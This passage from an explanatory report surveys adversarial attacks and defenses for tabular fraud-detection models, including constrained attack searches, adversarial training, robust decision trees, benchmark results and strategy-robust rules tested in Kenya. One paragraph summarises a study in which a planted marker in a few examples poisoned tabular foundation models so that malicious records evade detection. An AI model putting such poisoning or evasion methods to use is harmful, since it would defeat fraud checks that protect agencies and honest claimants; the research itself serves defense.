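A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If the applicant asks for $9,000 instead, the instalment falls to $298.93, and a record with any other figure is invalid.

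The applicant does not control other fields because the institution fills them in. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes lenders that calculate extra fields after the applicant submits the form, so she may not know they exist. If a record breaks a validity rule, the lender's software may also set it aside before the model scores it.

A feasible attack is an altered record that is valid and changes only fields the attacker controls. Researchers have often left out part of this definition. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that 33 of 53 studies considered which fields an attacker can change, but only 13 also covered both valid formats and relations between fields.

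Someone has to write the validity rules or find them in the data. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) finds them with database software that searches for combinations of values that almost never occur together. In data on phishing websites, for example, a page whose links are all empty can't have 20% of its links pointing to other sites. The software allows a few exceptions because real data contain errors.

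Some rules found this way may only reflect coincidences in the data. If the rules are too strict, the model never trains against some changes that people can make, and if they are too loose, it loses accuracy by learning to resist impossible records. A benefit agency could take many of its rules from its own forms and regulations, which should be safer than inferring them.

### Putting the rules into the search

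Zeng and colleagues build these rules into the search with a mask and a repair step. The mask is a list with a 1 for every field the attacker can change and a 0 for every field he can't. The computer multiplies each proposed change by the mask, which cancels changes to protected fields. It then brings the record back within the budget and repairs any broken rules. For instance, it may set the column with the largest value in a category to 1 and the others to 0, or recalculate the instalment.

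In the housing example, the claimant declared $900, her employer reported $1,400, and the gap is $500. Suppose the search proposes to raise her declared earnings by $100, cut the employer's figure by $100 and cut the gap by $300. The mask cancels the change to the employer's figure. The repair step then recalculates the gap as $1,400 − $1,000 = $400, so the gap falls by $100 instead of the proposed $300.

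Zeng and colleagues describe the mask and the repairs as part of an attack for testing models, but the training step can use the same search. As Vorobeychik notes, adversarial training works with altered records from any source, including a model of how human attackers behave.

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use a similar repair step. During the search, they also subtract a penalty for each rule a record breaks. They suspect that an earlier method failed partly because it didn't check the rules between steps, and so could get stuck among invalid records. The reassuring results that Mądry and colleagues got on images may therefore not carry over to forms.

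When the budget is a distance, repairing categories can undo every change made to them. With the budget of 0.1 that Zeng and colleagues use, a 1 can fall only to 0.9 and a 0 can rise only to 0.1. The original category remains the largest, so the repair step always restores it. Training would therefore never include a record altered to name a different bank, although that may be one of the easiest changes for a claimant to make.

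### A budget in money

Dalvi and colleagues gave each change a cost, but researchers working on images later used distances instead. Kireev and colleagues return to costs, giving each field a manipulation cost that can differ between raising the value and lowering it. The total cost of an attack is the sum over the fields it changes. The set *S* then contains every valid record that the attacker can reach for, say, $30.

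How dangerous a field is depends on its weight relative to the cost of changing it. Suppose a linear score has a weight of 2 on a field that costs $100 per unit to change, and a weight of 1 on a field that costs $20 per unit. An attacker with $10 can lower the score by 0.2 through the first field or by 0.5 through the second, so he will choose the cheaper field despite its smaller weight. If costs are proportional to the size of the change, the worst-case reduction is the budget times the largest ratio of weight to cost per unit, so training pushes down that ratio instead of the weights.

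Finding a real attack within a money budget can take thousands of calls to the model and several seconds for a single record, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. Kireev and colleagues therefore let the search make partial switches between categories, with half a switch costing half as much as the cheapest full one. Projection onto the budget then becomes a fast, standard calculation.

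The enlarged set contains every real attack within the budget, along with some impossible ones, such as a payment from a device that is half Android. The repair step, by contrast, keeps every category whole. Using the enlarged set makes training faster, but the model may lose some accuracy because it is also trained against records that can't exist. Kireev and colleagues also treat the changeable fields as independent, so their version doesn't handle links between fields, such as the loan formula.

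The budget can also vary by case, because someone who expects $2,000 from a false claim will spend more on it than someone who expects $200. In the version of the method with varying budgets, each record's budget is the attacker's gain minus the minimum profit he will accept. If he wants at least $100, he will spend up to $1,900 on the larger claim and up to $100 on the smaller one. Kireev and colleagues suggest also subtracting the expected loss from getting caught, so a higher penalty or a higher chance of detection would shrink the budget.

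The agency doesn't need exact prices. If it assumes costs that are too low, it prepares for a stronger attacker than it will face and loses some accuracy but no protection. But even a safe lower limit may be hard to find. For an experiment on Twitter bots, Kireev and colleagues could assume that attackers buy accounts and retweets on darknet markets, whereas there is no published price for getting a landlord to backdate a tenancy.

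Instead of using adversarial training, an agency could drop every field that a claimant can change. No attack within the assumed limits would then work. Kireev and colleagues use this as a baseline, because adversarial training is worthwhile only if it produces a more accurate model. On the Twitter data, adversarial training could barely improve on that baseline, but on home loans, dropping the fields left a model only slightly better than chance.

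### Why decision trees need another method

Many fraud detectors use decision trees instead of neural networks. A tree sorts cases through a series of tests, each comparing one field with a threshold, such as whether the account is less than three months old. Most systems combine many trees. A random forest averages their predictions, while boosting software such as XGBoost adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors.

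A tree's output changes only when a field crosses a threshold. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the search described above has no direction to follow.

One way around this is to find harmful changes by trial and error. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity models, the researchers attack a finished model with a random search, add altered records equal to 25% of the original training set, and retrain the model. This method works with any kind of model. However, the added records exploit the old model's weaknesses, and the retrained model may have new ones.

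Another approach changes how the computer builds each tree. The ordinary algorithm tries every field and every possible threshold, and keeps the split that best separates fraudulent from legitimate cases. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the split that separates them best after an attacker has changed the records to make the separation as poor as possible. The attacker can only move cases near the threshold across it. Each of these could end up on either side, so 20 of them have more than a million possible arrangements, and the computer has to approximate the worst one.

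Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, use a simple approximation:

1. Choose a field and a threshold, and list the cases that an attacker could move across it.
2. Take these cases one at a time, and put each on whichever side makes the split look worse.
3. Score the split on that arrangement.
4. Repeat for every field and threshold, and keep the split with the best score.

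An example with six cases in two classes illustrates adversarial training. The ordinary threshold separates the classes perfectly, but an attacker can move one case across it from each side, which reduces accuracy to four out of six. A different threshold misclassifies one case, but the attacker can't move any case across it, so accuracy is five out of six with or without an attack.

How far a case can move depends on the field and the direction. For instance, spammers can register new domain names more cheaply than they can rent new servers, and malware authors can add useless code libraries more easily than they can remove ones their programs need. An expert rates the difficulty of raising and of lowering each field as negligible, low, medium or high, and the algorithm allows smaller movements where the difficulty is higher.

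*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) presents a related algorithm with a setting that trades accuracy on ordinary users for resistance to attackers. An agency could use this setting to decide openly how many more honest people it is willing to flag.

Kireev and colleagues object that these tree methods limit each field separately. Under such limits, an attacker who can change one field can also change all the others at the same time, so the training can't represent a total budget. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) write in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* that, as far as they know, researchers had always chosen the limits arbitrarily. They instead set the limit at the size of change that makes an undefended forest misjudge about 10% of the cases it had judged correctly. This makes tests comparable across datasets, but the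 limit isn't based on an attacker's budget.

Trees do have one advantage for a public body that must justify its decisions. According to Gerlach and colleagues, the body can generally calculate exactly whether any change within the limit would alter a tree model's decision on a given case, which isn't practical for the best neural networks. This can take up to an hour per case for a large model, so it is more useful for checking a finished model than for training one.

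### If the agency is wrong about the attacker

All of these methods assume that the agency knows which fields people can change and by how much. The linear example shows what happens if it doesn't. The table gives the worst-case scores for the same fraudulent claim, still with a budget of 0.3 per field.

| What the attacker can really change | Weights 2 and 1 | Weights 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Account newness | −0.1, escapes | 0.2, flagged |
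| Past overpayments | 0.2, flagged | −0.1, escapes |
| Both | −0.4, escapes | −0.4, escapes |

Weights of 1 and 2 are safer than the original weights against a claimant who switches accounts, but worse against an official who can edit the agency's files, because the defense has moved weight onto the field the official controls. Neither set of weights helps if the attacker can change both fields. In Colombia, where the evidence suggests that officials altered the interview answers, they could have changed almost any field.

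Misjudging the attacker's motive can also do harm. On the home loan data, some models that Kireev and colleagues trained against an attacker with a fixed budget let an attacker who chose targets by their value make larger profits.

### If the labels are wrong

Adversarial training keeps the original label on every record it alters. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to having a labeler who copies the answer from a nearby example. This is usually safe with images, since a picture of a 7 with faint noise added is still a picture of a 7.

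Changing a fraudulent benefit claim can make it true, as when a claimant raises her declared earnings from $900 to the correct $1,400. If adversarial training makes this change but keeps the label "fraudulent", it will push the model towards flagging an honest claim. Kireev and colleagues don't require an altered record to keep its true class, because they regard any affordable change that gets the attacker what he wants as a threat. A benefit agency, however, has to exclude changes that make a false claim true.

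Some labels are wrong before training starts, because undetected frauds are labelled as legitimate cases. Step 1 of the training leaves these cases unaltered and step 5 lowers their scores, so the model becomes more lenient towards the people who were best at avoiding detection. Unresolved cases cause a similar problem. For example, training a model on the returns that the IRS selects would mean leaving out the many unresolved ones or guessing their labels. Random audits would supply correct labels for a small sample of cases, including some frauds that the current model misses.

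## How much protection does adversarial training give in tests?

In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues attacked trained models on four public datasets, three from private finance and one simulated. Adversarial training tripled a model's score under attack on loan records, from 0.105 to 0.316, but made little or no clear difference on the three datasets of card and online payments.

| Dataset | Records | Share positive | Positive cases in each test, roughly |
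|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 1,340,968 | 20% | 5,400 |
| Online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | 410 |
| Simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 160 |
| Real card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | 10 |

A positive case is a fraud or, in the loan data, a default. The last column is calculated from how Zeng and colleagues sampled the data. They took a random tenth of each dataset and kept a fifth of that for testing.

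The tests covered a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two and a logistic regression. The main attack follows the gradient for ten steps and can move each numerical field by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. XGBoost has no useful gradient, so its tests used Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the ones that work.

### Why one attack gave 3.7 successes or 2,832

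In one version of the gradient attack on the undefended network, Zeng and colleagues let the attack change any field and ignore the validity rules. The score on the loans fell from 0.308 to 0.105. A model that ranked every default below every repaid loan would score about 0.11, so the attack had almost completely reversed the ranking.

However, nearly all of the altered loans were invalid. When Zeng and colleagues removed the invalid ones afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained over three runs. When they instead enforced the rules at every step and let the attack change only the fields an applicant controls, it produced an average of 2,832.3 successful attacks, all valid.

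The instalment formula explains most of the gap. The $10,000 loan in the earlier example had an instalment of $332.14. An unrestricted attack might cut the amount to $9,500 and raise the instalment to $335, if each change makes the loan look safer to the model. The two figures no longer match, so the filter removes the record. A repair during the attack resets the instalment to $315.54, and the search continues for other changes that work. The 3.7 therefore measures how often an attacker who ignored the formula happened to satisfy it. A real applicant would never have this problem, because the lender calculates the instalment.

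Repairs alone produced 2,071 valid successes. The number of valid successes rose when the attacker lost access to some fields, while the total, valid or not, stayed at about 2,830. The rise probably occurred because the restriction kept the search away from credit records, where it could break other rules, for instance by listing more open accounts than total accounts.

The table gives the undefended network's PR-AUC under each procedure.

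| | No attack | Any change allowed | Invalid records removed afterwards | Repairs during the attack | Repairs, and only fields the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| Real card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.598 | – | – |

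A poor test procedure can make a model look safer or weaker than it is. The loan model looks safe if testers remove invalid records only after the attack, although applicants could easily fool it. Letting the attack change records in any way makes the model for simulated payments look useless, but most of the damage came from impossible records. The real card payment data has no validity rules to enforce because its publisher anonymized the fields.

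The procedure can also change which model an agency would buy. Under an unrestricted Square Attack on the online payments, the neural network did best and XGBoost worst, but after filtering they swapped places. Zeng and colleagues did not test XGBoost against an attacker who follows the rules from the start, so neither ranking shows how it would do in that case.

Other recent work has the same problem. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* gives one network-intrusion model a worst-case rating of 73 out of 100 under attacks designed for images, because the rating heavily discounts impossible records. The same model's rating drops to 13 under attacks that respect the data's categories. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) reports accuracy only for records that pass a validity check.

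*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast with poisoning in models that use a set of labeled examples each time they make a prediction. Planting an artificial marker in 10 of 2,000 examples let at least 96% of malicious network records with the same marker evade detection. An attacker who could only choose which real, correctly labeled examples went into the set did no consistent harm.

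### Who controls the useful fields

The attack on the loans works because applicants control fields that the model relies on, such as the amount, term, purpose and stated income. Restricting the attack to those fields gave the model no protection.

On the online payments, the same restriction cut the number of valid successes from 93.7 to 4.3 and brought the score back to 0.412, close to the 0.433 without an attack. Most of the useful information was in fields that Zeng and colleagues assumed a fraudster can't change, such as the platform's internal risk data. If fraudsters can influence those fields, for example by building up a harmless-looking account history, the true score could be much closer to 0.079.

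Before it trains anything, an agency could check which data its model depends on. If the model depends mainly on employers' reports, manipulation by claimants may do little damage even without a defense. If it depends on what claimants declare, the loan result is the better guide.

Both results may be too optimistic, because an attack with this budget can never switch a category, such as the type of card.

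### How the defenses did

Zeng and colleagues trained the neural network against the gradient attack and compared this training with two other defenses. The scores below are for valid attacks on fields the attacker controls, except on the real card payments, where the attacker could make any change.

| | No defense | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
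| Online payments | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| Real card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

The result is clear only for the loans, where adversarial training raised the score by 0.211 and the standard deviation between runs was 0.004 or less. On the online payments, the gain was 0.041 with standard deviations of 0.033 and 0.023, so three runs aren't enough to rule out chance. The gain on the simulated payments is uncertain for the same reason. Each test on the real card payments included only about ten frauds, so the small drop in score there means very little.

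Clipping moves any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. It had almost no chance of working, because the attack moves a field by at most a tenth of a standard deviation and most altered values stay well inside the limit. Clipping also hides extreme values that may be signs of fraud. This could be why all three payment scores were lower with clipping than with no defense, although the drop on the real card payments is too small to mean much.

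The ensemble had the best score on the real card payments, but on the online payments it scored slightly below the 0.035 expected from a random ranking. Averaging several models helps little if the same changes can fool most of them.

### Is 0.316 a good score?

The adversarially trained loan model scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended network did with no attack (0.316 against 0.308). A lender that switched from the undefended network to the trained model would therefore be no worse off under this attack than it had been with honest applicants.

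The attack may still hurt the new model, but we can't tell how much because Zeng and colleagues don't report how that model scores without an attack. If it scores 0.32, it is nearly immune, but if it scores 0.40, the attack still does a lot of damage.

The undefended network is also a weak baseline, since a random ranking would score 0.20. An undefended XGBoost model scored 0.360 after Zeng and colleagues filtered out invalid attacks, and its score on honest records is probably close to that. A lender with few manipulative applicants might do better with that model.

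The conditions also favored the defense, because Zeng and colleagues trained the network against the same kind of attack they used in the test, with the same budget. On the other hand, the test may exaggerate the harm of manipulation. An applicant who asks for a smaller loan may be more likely to repay it, but the test still counts her as defaulting.

### The same defense on other networks

*Tabular Bench*, an older benchmark, shows how much the result depends on the network. Simonetto and colleagues trained five types of neural network on data from the same lender and used a stronger attack. It starts with the gradient, then switches to a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the most promising altered records. Each cell below gives the share of bad loans caught with ordinary training, then with adversarial training.

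| Network | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% → 73.9% | 7.9% → 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% → 69.5% | 0.0% → 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% → 65.5% | 2.4% → 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% → 15.6% | 53.6% → 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% |

Adversarial training protected two of the networks well and did little for a third. The other two stopped catching most or all bad loans, even with no attack. The results for TabTransformer alone would give an agency a very misleading idea of what to expect from TabNet.

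Test results depend as much on the strength of the attack as on the network. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues found that an older gradient attack had no effect on the undefended TabTransformer, which still caught 69.5% of bad loans. The newer gradient attack that FraudBench uses cut the share caught to 27.1%, and adding a genetic algorithm cut it to 7.9%. FraudBench did not include the genetic algorithm, so its adversarially trained loan model might score below 0.316 against the combined attack.

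Protection can also vanish when the attacker has a larger budget than the designers planned for. On a dataset of phishing websites, an adversarially trained TabNet model caught 91.8% of the phishing sites when it was attacked, but caught none when the attacker had ten times the budget.

### What honest people pay

A defended model may also make more mistakes about people who aren't manipulating anything. One way to measure this is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random bad case above a random good one. On the loan data, adversarial training lowered AUC by 0.006 or less for TabTransformer, RLN and VIME, but by 0.030 for STG and 0.066 for TabNet.

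Even a small change in AUC can come with many more false selections if the threshold stays fixed. The figures below apply the TabTransformer results to 1,000 loans, of which 201 go bad.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Bad loans caught, no attack | 140 | 148 |
| False selections, no attack | 307 | 358 |
| Bad loans caught under attack | 16 | 141 |

Adversarial training adds about 51 false selections when nobody manipulates their records, and catches about 125 more bad loans when everyone with a bad loan does. The actual trade-off depends on how many people manipulate their records, which neither benchmark estimates. The lender could raise the threshold to avoid some false selections, but it would then catch fewer bad loans.

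TabNet's phishing result is much less impressive once false selections are included. Adversarial training raised the share of phishing sites caught under attack from 11.0% to 91.8%, but it also raised the share of legitimate sites flagged from about 5% to 59%. Simonetto and colleagues measured robustness only on the phishing sites, so a model that flagged every site would score 100%. A benefit agency should therefore always require the false selection rate alongside a robustness figure.

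A model can have high accuracy and still miss almost everything it is meant to detect. On a dataset where 0.7% of network connections came from hacked computers, the adversarially trained TabNet was 99.3% accurate but caught only 0.2% of those connections.

The most realistic estimate of how much adversarial training reduces performance on unmanipulated data comes from Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software. In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Romano and colleagues (2023) trained boosted decision trees on real card payments. Their simulated fraudster could change only what a real one might, such as the amount, time, location or card. They then recalculated the fields that depend on these. For example, if the fraudster switched cards, the number of payments from that card in the past 24 hours went back to one.

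In tests by Melo and colleagues, adversarial training prevented performance losses of about 30% under moderate attacks, but reduced performance by 4% to 7% when there was no attack. They assigned a cost to each change an attacker could make, from 3 points for disguising the network connection to 49 for using an entirely new card. Interviews with fraud experts helped them set these costs, which they describe as illustrative, so the results might differ with other costs.

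Not every test finds that adversarial training worsens performance on unaltered data. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) reports that it improved AUC on unaltered credit records. This could happen if the original model relied on accidental patterns in its training data, but one result from a small study is a poor basis for expecting adversarial training to protect a model without reducing its performance on unaltered data.

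### From private finance to public agencies

FraudBench mixes records from different dates at random, so each model is trained and tested on cases from the same period, whereas an agency has to train on last year's claims and judge this year's. The simulated attacker also never learns from a refusal or changes method, so the results are little help in estimating how long a defense would last.

The attack budget is hard to relate to real behavior. If stated incomes have a standard deviation of $30,000, the attack can change an applicant's income by at most $3,000, but an applicant willing to lie could just as easily add $20,000. Zeng and colleagues call their budget a stress test and suggest that later work measure the budget in money, as Kireev and colleagues do.

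Lending models are also easier to train than models for public administration. The loan data include only loans that the company approved and that borrowers had either repaid or defaulted on, so every record has a known outcome. A benefit agency usually learns the truth only about the claims it investigates. Fraud may also be far rarer among benefit claims than default was among these loans, one in five of which went bad. The same increase in the false selection rate would then affect many more honest people for each fraud caught.

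Evidence from public agencies could settle some of this, but a brief search of research papers found no public account of an agency using an adversarially trained model to make or guide decisions. This is weak evidence that no agency does, because the search didn't cover news reports, procurement records or government registers of algorithms, and an agency might keep such a defense secret.

In one known attack, criminals used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past the facial recognition that a Chinese government tax office used to validate invoices, and obtained $77 million. Adversarial training wasn't the obvious remedy. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) recommends replacing the face check with fingerprints or, better still, having people register in person and receive a cryptographic key for signing their invoices.

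## Can a rule be designed so that gaming it does not pay?

Adversarial training prepares a model for an attacker who does as much damage as possible within a fixed limit on changes to the data. Most people who want something from a public agency change their records only if they expect the change to leave them better off. An agency that can predict when they will do this can take it into account when choosing its rule.

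The evidence for this approach consists of theory, simulations and one large field experiment in Kenya. The experiment tested simple linear rules that researchers ran through a phone app, so it is only indirect evidence about public agencies.

### The agency moves first

Hardt and colleagues call the problem strategic classification and treat it as a game with two moves. The agency publishes a rule *f* that accepts or rejects every possible record. Each person, whose honest record is *x*, then submits the record *y* that gives the highest value of

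*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*)

Here *f*(*y*) is 1 if the rule accepts the record and 0 otherwise, and *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of turning *x* into *y*, measured as a share of what acceptance is worth. The agency knows these costs and how common each honest record is. It looks for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes after everyone has responded. Changing a record doesn't change whether someone qualifies.

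The agency has to commit to its rule before people respond to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after a model in which one firm moves before its rival. An agency that retrains its model after each round of manipulation isn't playing this game, because it only responds to what people did last time.

### Moving a cut-off

Suppose a housing agency pays a $1,000 repair grant to households with a need score of at least 60. A household can inflate its score for $100 a point, for instance by paying a surveyor to describe minor defects as serious ones.

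With the grant's value set to 1, each point costs *c* = 0.1. If households are willing to break even, each will buy at most 1/*c* = 10 points. With a published cut-off of 60, every household with an honest score of 50 or more therefore gets the grant. To keep out those below 60, the agency has to raise the cut-off by 1/*c*, to 70. A household with an honest score of 59 would then need 11 points, which cost more than the grant is worth.

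The agency now makes no mistakes, and gaming the score doesn't pay for households that don't qualify. However, some households that do qualify now have to game it. A household with an honest score of 65 must spend $500 on inflating it, and gets no grant if it refuses to exaggerate.

The cut-off has to rise further as manipulation gets cheaper. At $20 a point, it would have to rise by 50 points, to 110. If the scale ends at 100, no cut-off can separate the two groups at that price.

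### When the best rule is hard to find

The grant is an easy case because there is only one score and every point is equally hard to gain. Most records have many fields, and how hard it is to change a record can depend on both the record someone starts with and the one she wants. If the agency accepts a record, it also lets in everyone who can easily change their own record to match, so it can't judge each record separately. Even with only 50 possible records, there are more than a quadrillion ways to choose which ones to accept.

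Hardt and colleagues proved that finding even a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard for general costs. No known algorithm is guaranteed to do it in a reasonable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result holds even if the costs behave like ordinary distances. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that it is also hard to find a local optimum, a rule that no small change would improve.

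The problem becomes tractable if the costs are "separable", meaning that each record has a value and the cost of moving to a better record depends only on the difference between the two records' values. The records then line up on a single scale, as they do for the grant, and the agency only has to choose a cut-off.

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) gives another tractable case for linear rules. Everyone must face the same cost function, and every unqualified person must value acceptance at least as much as every qualified person does. A flat grant roughly meets the second condition, since everyone would receive the same amount. The first is less realistic, because only some people have a friendly landlord or a skilled tax preparer. If either condition fails, finding the linear rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data can be NP-hard.

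These results concern the hardest cases. An agency may still find a good rule for a particular program, but it can't count on software to find the best one.

### Fitting the rule to the response

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, make the problem easier by studying rules that set an amount instead of accepting or rejecting people. The rule pays *α* + *β*′*x*, where *x* is a list of fields, *β* is the list of weights on them, and *α* is the intercept, which everyone receives. The agency knows the right payment *y* for a sample of people and wants its payments to be as close as possible to the right ones.

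Suppose a rule uses one field, and each unit added to that field gains a person *β*. Changing the field by *m* units costs her ½*cm*², so the next unit costs about *cm*, which rises with each unit. She keeps going until the next unit would cost as much as it gains her. This happens when *cm* = *β*, so she changes the field by *β*/*c* units.

With several fields, the costs form a matrix *C*. Its diagonal shows how hard each field is to change, and the other entries show whether changing one field makes another easier or harder to change. Someone whose honest record is *x* will submit

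*x* + *C*⁻¹*β*

The strategy-robust rule uses the values of *α* and *β* that minimize the average of

[*y* − *α* − *β*′(*x* + *C*⁻¹*β*)]²

Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear rule, minimizes the same expression without the term *C*⁻¹*β*, so it assumes that people will behave as they did before the rule existed. If manipulation is extremely expensive, that term almost disappears and the two methods give nearly the same rule.

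A field's weight affects both how far people move the field and how much each unit of movement raises their payment. With one field, manipulation raises the payment by *β*²/*c*, so halving the weight cuts the increase to a quarter. The person spends exactly half of that increase on the manipulation.

### Why unequal ability does the harm

Ada should receive $100 and Ben $200. Their honest scores are 100 and 200, so an agency that pays $1 a point gets both payments right.

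Suppose Ada and Ben are equally good at manipulation, and at this rate each adds 60 points. Their payments rise to $160 and $260. The agency can correct this by subtracting $60 from everyone's payment through the intercept. In simulations, Björkegren and colleagues likewise found that cheap manipulation doesn't make predictions less accurate when everyone has the same ability. But it still wastes the $30 that Ada and Ben each spend on it, and an applicant who stays honest gets $60 less than she should.

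Now suppose Ada adds 120 points and Ben adds none. The average increase is still 60, but Ada's payment is $220 and Ben's is $200. Subtracting $60 leaves them with $160 and $140. Changing the intercept cannot put Ben ahead again, because it changes both payments by the same amount.

The agency can do better by lowering the weight, which gives Ada less reason to manipulate. The table assumes that her response is proportional to the weight and that the agency sets the intercept to get the average payment right.

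| Payment per point | Ada's score | Ben's score | Ada receives | Ben receives | Error for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 220 | 200 | $160 | $140 | $60 |
| $0.42 | 150 | 200 | $140 | $160 | $40 |
| $0 | 100 | 200 | $150 | $150 | $50 |

With the original weight, the agency would do worse than if it ignored the score and paid everyone $150. The strategy-robust weight, about $0.42, does better than either. Ada still manipulates and still gets too much, but the score remains useful.

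If Ben were the one who could manipulate easily, his extra points would widen the gap in the right direction. The agency could then pay both of them correctly with a weight of about $0.59. Manipulation can therefore help an agency if the people who find it easy are the ones who should get more.

A simulation by Björkegren and colleagues gives a more extreme example of unequal ability, in which half the people could manipulate ten times as easily as the rest. The ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on the training data but about 4,200 once people responded to it. The strategy-robust rule had an error of 7.3 in training and 6.9 in use, so an agency that chose between the two rules on past records would choose the wrong one.

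### The Kenya experiment

Björkegren and colleagues tested the method on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, including calls, texts and battery levels. It imitated the apps that lenders in Kenya use to set credit limits. Manipulation is a problem for those lenders. Bloomberg reported that one fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm and took $30,000 in a day. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid weekly rewards instead.

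In some weeks, participants got a flat payment however they used their phones, so the researchers could observe their natural behavior. In other weeks, the researchers paid them for a randomly chosen behavior at a randomly chosen rate. For example, a participant might earn 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for each incoming call. A few of these offers deducted money for a behavior instead.

The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behavior was to manipulate. By those estimates, a reward of one cent per action would lead a typical person to send about 29 extra texts a week but make only about two extra calls. People who described their technical skills as advanced found manipulation 9% easier than others did. Differences the survey didn't explain were much larger. Someone at the 90th percentile of ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

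The researchers then fitted standard and strategy-robust rules to predict characteristics such as income, intelligence and marital status, using at most three behaviors per rule. The standard rules used LASSO, a version of least squares that drops less useful fields. The standard rule for income paid for outgoing calls and incoming texts, and deducted money for outgoing texts. The strategy-robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters, and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to manipulate.

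In the last stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, if it classified them as having a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned the rule and whether participants could see it. Those who could see it got the formula in plain language and a calculator that showed how much they would earn by behaving differently.

The table shows the typical gap between what a rule paid people and what it should have paid them, measured as root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. The last two columns include only people whom the researchers had never paid for the behaviors in that rule in earlier weeks.

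| | Everyone, secret rule | Everyone, disclosed rule | No earlier payments, secret rule | No earlier payments, disclosed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 | $5.12 | $4.68 |
| Strategy-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 | $4.41 | $4.11 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the strategy-robust rule instead produced an error 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule. This comparison makes sense for an agency that keeps a standard rule secret and is thinking of publishing a better one. Disclosure raised the robust rule's own error by 11%.

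Both estimates are uncertain, with standard errors implying a range of roughly 11% to 34% for the standard rule and 1% to 18% for the switch. Among people with no earlier payments, disclosure didn't raise the error of either rule. This makes the 23% estimate less certain, but it doesn't show that disclosure is harmless, because the secret-rule figures for that group are very imprecise. The estimate of the robust rule's advantage after disclosure is more reliable, at 11% for everyone and 12% for people with no earlier payments.

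An agency may see a smaller advantage than this. The researchers chose which characteristics to test partly because the two methods produced different rules for them, and they acknowledge that this favors cases where manipulation matters. For income alone, the robust rule's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

Phone use also predicted the characteristics poorly, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, so much of the error had nothing to do with manipulation. A more accurate rule would have a smaller error to begin with and would probably put more weight on people's behavior, so disclosure might hurt it more in percentage terms. Participants also had only a week to respond to each offer, while claimants who deal with the same rule for years have more time to learn and can get help from advisers.

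### Can an agency measure the costs?

Designing a strategy-robust rule requires estimates of how hard or expensive it is for people to change each field. The direct way to get them is to vary the rule at random and see what people do. A benefit agency would probably struggle to justify paying some people less than others for an experiment. It could more easily vary the questions on a form, as Indonesia's government did with its questions about televisions and toilets.

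Asking people to guess the costs is cheaper than measuring them in an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 13 experts and 158 online workers about how Kenyans would respond to payments for different behaviors. The costs implied by the answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental ones. Even so, in simulations, a rule based on the survey achieved about 80% of the improvement that the experimental costs made possible for income, but none of it for intelligence.

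Rough estimates can work because the agency mainly needs to know which fields to avoid. The model in the Kenyan study predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, but the actual error was $4.64. It greatly overestimated the error of rules that relied on easily manipulated behavior, but this still led the researchers towards better rules. For the strategy-robust rules, it predicted an error of $4.02, close to the actual $4.13.

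The shape of the costs may be a bigger problem for public agencies. The formula assumes that small changes in behavior have almost no cost and that the cost rises steadily for larger ones. This fits phone use reasonably well, since participants' responses were roughly proportional to the payment, although they responded less to deductions. Lying on a form may be different. If a claimant risks the same penalty for hiding $50 of earnings as for hiding $500, most of the cost comes with the first dollar. People might then ignore small rewards for lying and respond strongly to larger ones, which the formula *β*/*c* wouldn't predict.

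### Who pays for a stricter rule

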